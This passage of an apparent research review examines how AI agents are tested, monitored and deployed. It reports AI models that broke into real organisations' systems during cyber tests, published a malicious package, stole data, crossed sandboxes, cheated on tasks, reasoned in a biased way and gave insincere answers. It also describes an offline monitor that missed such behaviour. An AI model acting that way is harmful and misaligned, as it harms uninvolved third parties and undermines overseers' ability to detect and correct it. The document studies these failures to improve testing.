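Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. To test how well these researchers could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave less, which is better than chance but not by enough to rely on.

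Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to two more OpenAI models. When given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though users wrote those messages more than a year before the behaviour existed. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. These larger errors are unsurprising, since about two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

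Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether both methods are picking up dangerous tendencies or mostly reflecting ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

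### Coverage as a matter of sample size

Williams and colleagues claim that their method "largely decomposes coverage into a sample-size problem" and an auditing problem. On their account, a developer who replays enough conversations and can spot misbehaviour in them well enough no longer has to imagine every situation in advance. This is a real advance within the conversations that OpenAI can replay, since nobody had to think of a scenario that would elicit calculator hacking.

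The study's errors show that a third term, the fidelity of the simulated environment, is missing. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A sample ten times as large would have made the forecast more precise without correcting that error. Fidelity matters at least as much as sample size, and for agents it is harder to achieve.

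Random sampling also represents conversations in proportion to how often they occur, but coverage depends on harm as well. OpenAI says the method is practical only for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A rarer failure will probably not appear in the sample, as the earlier arithmetic on clean records showed, but may still matter most. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, but it cannot reveal a danger that arises only from tools the old model never had. They recommend keeping adversarial tests for such cases.

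A shared grading error is harder to notice. The same graders produce both the forecast and the post-release figure it is checked against, so any misbehaviour they overlook is missing from both. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use in the misbehaviour the graders detect.

Independent checks are difficult because the evidence is private. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the comparison with real use, and Sheahan and Carroll, who tested the public alternative, also worked on the original study. Another developer could repeat the comparison with its own traffic to see whether the results depend on OpenAI's models and users.

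The choice of traffic may be the most important limit for agents. The checked forecasts are based on ChatGPT traffic, and the coding sessions come from OpenAI's own staff working in OpenAI's scaffold. The study left out all API traffic, so it does not cover agents that other companies build through the API with their own instructions, tools and permissions. A company that runs such an agent has the records needed to replay its work, but the developer deciding whether to release the next model may not.

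## Surveys and records of agents in use

Records of agents' past work show which conditions they encounter most often, and a tester can compare those conditions with the ones in a test suite. Developers hold most of these records. Finding out what companies test is harder, and the evidence comes from surveys of people who build agents and audits of the documents companies publish.

### How long agents work unattended

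Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and Anthropic's API. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, but these cover only one product, where most users are programming. The API carries traffic from thousands of customers' agents, although the researchers could analyse its tool calls only individually, because they had no reliable way to join them into sessions.

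The median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of unattended work from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks part of it may come from users learning to trust the agent with more, which a developer can't observe before release.

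Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions rather than minutes in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude Code took about 12 actions per message for users whom a classifier rated as experts and five for those rated as novices. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out automated use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes much of the longest unattended work.

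Requests to agents seem to be getting larger. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours' work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Some of this increase may come from users sending more requests. If 1% of all requests were this large, a user who sent two in a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one large request, and a user who sent 30 would have a 26% chance. The figures are good evidence that more people now give agents a day's work, but weaker evidence that the typical request has grown.

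### What human approval amounts to

In a random sample of nearly a million tool calls on its API, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call from the surrounding text and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

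A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of calls, but if they were spread evenly, 55% of 100-call jobs would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true share lower, but calculating it would require data that links calls into jobs.

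User involvement may be a weak check on agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test used 1,053 paid participants in a prepared coding environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

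The participants' own files were not at risk, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the drop over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests. Users do read some things, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Permission settings also changed after the models were deployed. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests turned off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. As a result, earlier tests that assumed a person would see each command resembled fewer actual sessions.

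### Fields of work and tools

Software dominates the usage records, but its share depends on what is counted. It makes up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. It accounts for 90% of the downloads counted in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other systems. Neither figure measures software's share of jobs. For example, if coding jobs took 50 tool calls each and customer-service jobs took five, coding would account for 91% of calls even if the two kinds of job were equally common.

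The mix of tasks is also changing. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent deploying, configuring and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A benchmark of bug fixes would therefore have resembled about a third of sessions at the start of this period and about a fifth at the end. The growing categories include work on running systems, where mistakes are often harder to undo than a bad edit in a repository.

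Agents' tools have also shifted towards taking action. Stein divided them into tools that read, tools that analyse and tools that act, for example by editing a file or making a payment. The last group grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein could not observe whether agents ever called the tools.

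Stein's collection contains 177,436 tools created over 16 months, or about 11,000 a month. A list of tools a developer fixes before release will therefore soon be out of date, although few of the new tools can matter much individually. Other agents also help make a growing share of them. Stein detected AI help in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

A developer's staff are a poor sample of its users. Johnston and colleagues found that during one week of June 2026, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 10.7% of users inside OpenAI. Among the OpenAI users, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. They warn that use inside OpenAI is not typical, though they think it may show how people elsewhere will use agents in the future. The replayed Codex sessions that OpenAI used to study its agents came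 from these same employees.

### How builders test their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) is the most detailed survey of testing. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Most of the results concern the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. These agents worked under close supervision, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About half served the company's own employees, whose managers can more easily tolerate and correct mistakes.

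Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams said that regulated fields have almost no public data and that each client's tools and procedures differ too much for a standard test.

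People judged the results in 74% of the surveyed systems, language models in 52% and fixed rules in 42%, with many systems using more than one method. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even in a random sample. After release, some teams had a language model rate its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-rated responses and a random selection of the high-rated ones. Without the random selection, the experts would not see mistakes in responses that the model rated highly.

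Several teams also reported that switching to a newer model could break an agent whose instructions and tests they had tuned to the old one, so some kept the old model running. A model's developer can't easily test for this, because the prompts belong to customers. Even a more capable model will be given many instructions written for its predecessor.

Smaller surveys have had similar results. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports on a survey of 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Three companies (11.1%) had structured test data with an automated process for running it. Another three (11.1%) relied entirely on user feedback after release to judge whether a new version was better.

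None of these samples is random. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, a course and their professional networks, and studied agents that had reached users, so companies whose agents failed in development are largely missing. *AlphaEval* approached 50 companies and heard from 54%. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, discarded nine of 89 survey responses because the descriptions did not show that the respondent had built such an agent. Pan and colleagues recommend reading their own results as evidence of how teams approach the work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. On that reading, the finding that many teams lack a formal test set is fairly secure, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

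### Safety results for the agent and for its model

Outsiders can check the surveys against published documents, which they can inspect without a company's cooperation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the Index's case studies counts only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini system.) The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

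Most of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of those models publish long safety reports, but the tests they report may not have included the agent's own tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze agents, which business customers configure from templates. The agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set them to run in the background without it. HubSpot can't foresee all the settings its customers will choose, and customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested the product, but doesn't give the method or the results.

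The Index measures disclosure, which may differ greatly from testing, since a company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% replied in some form, but only four offered substantive comments. The Index also leaves out specialised agents, such as those for legal work, and system cards published after its cut-off date. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The second edition changed the criteria for inclusion, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved.

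### Use and tests side by side

The table compares common conditions of use with common conditions of testing. The last column is a rough summary of published benchmarks, because nobody has counted what test suites contain. Private tests may differ.

| Part of the context | Common in use | Common in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length of work | Turns of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, with one in a thousand over 40 minutes | One task from a fresh start, often with a time limit, such as 50 minutes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
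| Tools | Tools that change files and accounts, chosen by the customer from a growing supply | A command line or a fixed set, such as the 101 tools in Gaia2 |
| Permissions | Access to real files and systems, with approval that users rarely refuse or an automated check | A sealed container or simulated database that the tester can reset |
| Users | Employees and customers who supply missing facts, interrupt and change their minds | Nobody, or a language model playing a customer |
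| Other agents | One agent at a time for about two thirds of outside Codex users, several for the rest | One agent alone |

Benchmarks differ from real use more in the permissions agents have than in the length of their tasks, because a mistake that a tester can erase by resetting a container may be permanent in deployment. A single benchmark task may require far more unattended work than an ordinary turn, and Anthropic argues that models can already handle more independence than users give them. But real sessions build on earlier work, which most benchmarks leave out.

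Johnston and colleagues' figures for parallel use are an upper limit on how often Codex agents affect each other's work, because two agents running at once may be working on unrelated projects.

Usage records can also give a rough estimate of how often a given change occurs, which the matched-pair experiments lacked. In Claude Code, newer users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic found that 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements, so users interrupt for this reason in between one turn in 400 and one in 220. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A tester with limited time might therefore begin with tests in which information is missing. These rates don't include changes that users make between turns, or changes in the environment that no user mentions.

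### What a quiet record is worth

Months of use with few problems may be evidence that an agent can safely handle conditions it was not tested in. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave this kind of evidence real weight in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of its own. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities.

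That sentence appears in METR's review of Anthropic's February draft, and METR (2026) repeated it in March after reviewing a revised version. METR (2025) had already listed the observed behaviour of deployed models among its evidence for an earlier review.

How much a quiet period should count depends on how likely trouble would have been to show. Suppose a model with some dangerous trait would cause a visible incident during the period with probability *v*, and a model without the trait never would. Then

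odds of the trait after a quiet period = odds before × (1 − *v*)

The quiet period cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were if *v* is 90%, but hardly changes them if *v* is 5%.

For several of the dangers in Anthropic's report, *v* is probably small. The report considers eight routes to catastrophe, including poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses that a model inserts into code to help later models. Either of these could succeed without any visible sign for months, so a few weeks without a visible incident are very weak evidence against them. METR uses the record as evidence for its overall conclusion and does not estimate how strong that evidence is for each route.

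The lack of reports of dramatic new abilities is better evidence, because users who found one would have strong reason to publicise it. It also supports Anthropic's claim that the model's autonomy is limited, for which METR thought the evidence was weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ended up believing that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

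"No major incidents" is also compatible with frequent smaller misbehaviour. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one internal set of long software tasks. METR and others had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which gave METR the impression that there might be more. Researchers found these cases by looking for them, and the cases had not led to incidents during weeks of public use.

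A quiet record is worth less again when monitoring is partial. METR recommended raising the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. Take a failure that only a monitor would notice. If the monitor sees a share *m* of sessions at random and recognises a share *s* of the failures in them, then the rule of three for *n* sessions without an alert becomes

3 ÷ (*n* × *m* × *s*)

If a million sessions pass without a flagged failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three in a million, provided the monitor checks every session and recognises every failure. If it checks only 10% of the sessions and recognises half of the failures in them, the bound rises to 60 in a million.

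Records of a model's deployment also come too late to inform the decision to release it. They can inform the decision about the next model, but only if the two models are alike. METR doubted that even Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were alike enough, because scale and training had changed so much between them that good behaviour in the first gave no strong assurance about the second. A record can also become outdated while the model stays the same. The quiet weeks of early 2026 came before the automated check replaced permission requests as the default, and rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT changed considerably during a single deployment.

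### Failures that stay out of the record

Some serious failures in use never become public incidents. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Of those under the automated check, 2.4% did. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from either percentage. The comparison may also be unfair if the two groups differed in other ways.

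To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic also excludes groups of actions that too few customers perform. This hides rare uses, where tests are most likely to have gaps. Other failures take a long time to appear. One team that builds an agent for health-insurance approvals told Pan and colleagues in an interview that it learns of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A few weeks without visible problems would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is working correctly.

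Developers also control much of what outsiders learn. Anthropic showed METR unpublished material under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reports that the only change was the rewording of one minor point. But readers can't know whether another developer has blocked a less favourable review. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact parts of a review but not block it.

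Careful measurement after release can also mislead. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent and found that its performance changed when the company had recorded no new release, so one could not tell from the release log whether an earlier test still applied. The raw scores also hid improvements in the agent because the mix of people reviewing its work had changed. A shift towards more lenient reviewers could similarly hide a decline.

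## Incidents that testing did not anticipate

After an agent fails, investigators can identify the conditions that led to the failure and check whether any earlier test included them. The best-documented case is a set of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. The models were taking cybersecurity tests of the kind Anthropic runs before a release, so the unanticipated conditions arose during pre-deployment evaluation.

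### Four break-ins during tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a fictional scenario, and the model tries to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the network, and machines that should have been sealed off could reach the internet. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The models also ran without the filters that block attacks in released products, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do.

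| Model | How the exercise went off course | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a document telling staff to install a software package that did not yet exist | Published a malicious package on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, then used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Broke into the real company's systems, took user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account |
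| An internal research model | The test environment shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system nearby, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's details |

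The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows 50 minutes. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It did so after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The review also missed a group of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

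The fourth incident happened in a test in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. That spring, the model's weeks of public use without major incidents reassured METR. The incident doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in a test, but it went unnoticed for about seven months. This is a reason to give less weight to an absence of reported incidents when nobody is looking for them.

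### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There was a reasonable case for this view. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and instructed them to attack. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so these details are not clear evidence that a target is real. The internal research model had also stopped once it recognised a real company, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic.

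Anthropic's September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), still treats the configuration error as the immediate cause but adds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

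The July view relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, so Anthropic inferred that it believed this and had attacked for that reason. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. The September assessment therefore added methods that depend less on those statements, and the results led Anthropic to revise its conclusion.

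### Tests for biased reasoning

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% and ignored the question of whether it was real after the other 27%.

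This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had a direct question to answer, and they lacked the original context, in which Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. A model with good reason to trust its instructions should discount a single sign that they are wrong, but not a long series of them. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the internet is real, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each independent sign doubles the odds, so after seven they are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. The signs in the incident were not independent, because one elaborate simulation could produce many of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically checked whether it was in a simulation.

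Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was almost zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. By then the model had seen more evidence that the systems were real, and a fair reading of that evidence would have raised the figure.

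Some results suggest that the answers were not entirely sincere either. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in 7%.

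The result was similar but milder for the internal research model. It spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real and classed 31% of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model classed 66% of the same evidence that way. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a rare accident. Unlike Mythos 5, it conceded at least some bias whenever Anthropic raised the issue.

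Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder to examine Mythos 5's activations. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the autoencoder's description contained some indication that the environment was real. These descriptions can include fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own.

### Tests for recklessness

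If a false belief had been the whole cause of the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by cutting a transcript shortly before a harmful action, changing something in the record, and letting the model continue many times. This matched pair begins partway through a run, much like the paired continuations in Huang and colleagues' coding experiment. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached a real system.

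| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the real company's site in about 69% |
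| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note that access was prohibited | 0% |
| Internal model | An offer to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, yet it acted just as often. Belief may still have mattered, because a model that writes that its target may be real can still consider a simulation far more likely, and the plain statement in the next row did stop the original plan. But the model continued despite a possibility of harm that it had acknowledged.

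Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real therefore had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but evidence about whether it had permission to attack had a large effect. Without prompting, the model questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in the reasoning for only 1.5% of reruns.

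Anthropic next inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in its record, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed. A test that checks compliance immediately after giving a rule would therefore have found much higher compliance than one that waits a few turns.

The internal model's decision to stop, which was described as encouraging in the July report on the basis of a single run, also turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which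 assumption is closer to the truth.

These reruns all began with a record in which a model had already made much progress towards an attack, so the model may partly have been continuing that pattern. Anthropic also used language models to classify the results, and is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

One incident occurred outside Anthropic, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a configuration error can't explain these actions.

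In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the scaffold's summary of Mythos 5's earlier work in that incident, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was about to attack was real and unconnected with the test. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm somebody. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every rerun. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 reruns out of 25. A test that only asked the model what it should do would have missed the problem, which is another reason to be cautious about forecasts based on multiple-choice answers.

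### The combination nobody had tested

Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and set a task with no intended solution within its scope.

A covering array like the one described earlier would have included this pair only if somebody had listed "whether the task can be done" as a factor. Testers usually try to remove tasks with no solution, as in AGNI and SWE-Shift, because such tasks can't measure skill. Removing them also removes the condition that mattered here.

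Anthropic's description identifies a real gap in the tests but not a cause common to all four incidents. The internal model's target shut down and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its target, so both tasks became impossible during the run, and a check beforehand would have found nothing wrong. For Mythos 5, Anthropic thinks that publishing the package may have been the intended solution, in which case the task was solvable and the fault was that the registry was real. Mixed signs also explain little about Opus 4.7, which had correctly identified the company as real.

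Running the existing tests more times would not have made up for the missing one. When Anthropic later built that test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.18³).

The gap may also have affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic trained two versions, but only one was trained on a few early environments meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without these environments did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake.

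In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such environments and scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in scenarios designed to provoke bias. The copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Because the copy isn't the version Anthropic had rejected, the experiment can't show what releasing that version would have prevented. It does suggest that a test containing the missing conditions might have shown a clearer difference between the rejected and released versions.

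Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise is solvable and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Confirming solvability makes testing safer, but it also makes impossible tasks rarer in those tests, so someone has to test models on such tasks deliberately. Anthropic now does this with a simulated internet. UK AISI ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

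### Rebuilding the situation in simulation

Anthropic ran its replication with an automated auditor, a language model that invents the scenario and simulates everything the model under test interacts with. The model could solve each exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

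In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, did so only 22% of the time in this simulation, less often than either newer model. A low rate in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely on a real network.

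Anthropic gives several reasons to distrust the absolute rates. The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it. Nobody knows how often an impossible task or unclear permission arises in ordinary use. The models were also right whenever they concluded that the setting was simulated. In every severely harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the setting was fake. Mythos 5 judged the whole environment fake in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

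Since every harmful run involved such a conclusion, the rate has two factors:

harmful runs = share of runs in which the model calls the setting fake × share of those in which it acts harmfully

The newer models did better on both factors. But the first factor also depends on the auditor's skill. Clumsy details, such as messages from supposed people that sound machine-written, justify the model's conclusion and so can inflate the rate.

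Järviniemi and colleagues built a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios around the UK AISI incident, and the results depended heavily on the design. Their strictest measure was whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
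| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The second measure is narrower, so lower figures are expected. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both studies, but the size of its successor's improvement differs widely. Mythos 5's rate is about 2.5 times that of Mythos 5.1 in one study and 200 times in the other. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer Claude models more often recognised the exercise as a test of alignment, which could explain some of their better behaviour.

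A model can behave very differently in different versions of the same general situation. Anthropic had Opus 5 take over each of the three original transcripts for one turn, just before the harmful actions. Opus 5 declined to continue in every rerun of Mythos 5's transcript, in about half of the reruns of Opus 4.7's, and in almost none of the reruns of the internal model's.

### Why the incidents don't give a failure rate

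The incidents prove that the gap in testing existed, and the reruns explain much of how the failures developed, but they provide very little evidence of how common such failures are. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate at UK AISI was 9 in 43, or 21%, about 5,000 times as high. The first figure covers many exercises and models, while the second comes from one model repeatedly attempting one exercise. Neither sample resembles the work customers give Claude. The 82% from the replication doesn't measure how common the failures are either because, like the results of the matched-pair experiments, it applies only when the relevant conditions are present.

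Anthropic believes that these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. This is plausible for the break-ins but less convincing for milder behaviours, given Anthropic's own results. It tested models on simulated software, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Ordinary tasks sometimes become impossible too, for example because a service is down or the user lacks the right access, and usually no one records how often.

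Monitoring doesn't necessarily provide the missing count. One of Anthropic's offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions when Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor had access to the model's reasoning and treated the claim that the environment was simulated as true. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Newer monitors that can halt a run detected the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

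The published cases are also only those that someone looked for and chose to report. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Outsiders have relied mainly on Anthropic's own analysis of the four Anthropic cases and the one transcript it released, from Mythos 5. METR has agreed to investigate all four, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers a different subject.

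### Failures in ordinary products

Two well-known coding agent failures in July 2025 occurred during ordinary use. The models are now old, but both cases raise the question of whether a feasible test would have caught the fault before release.

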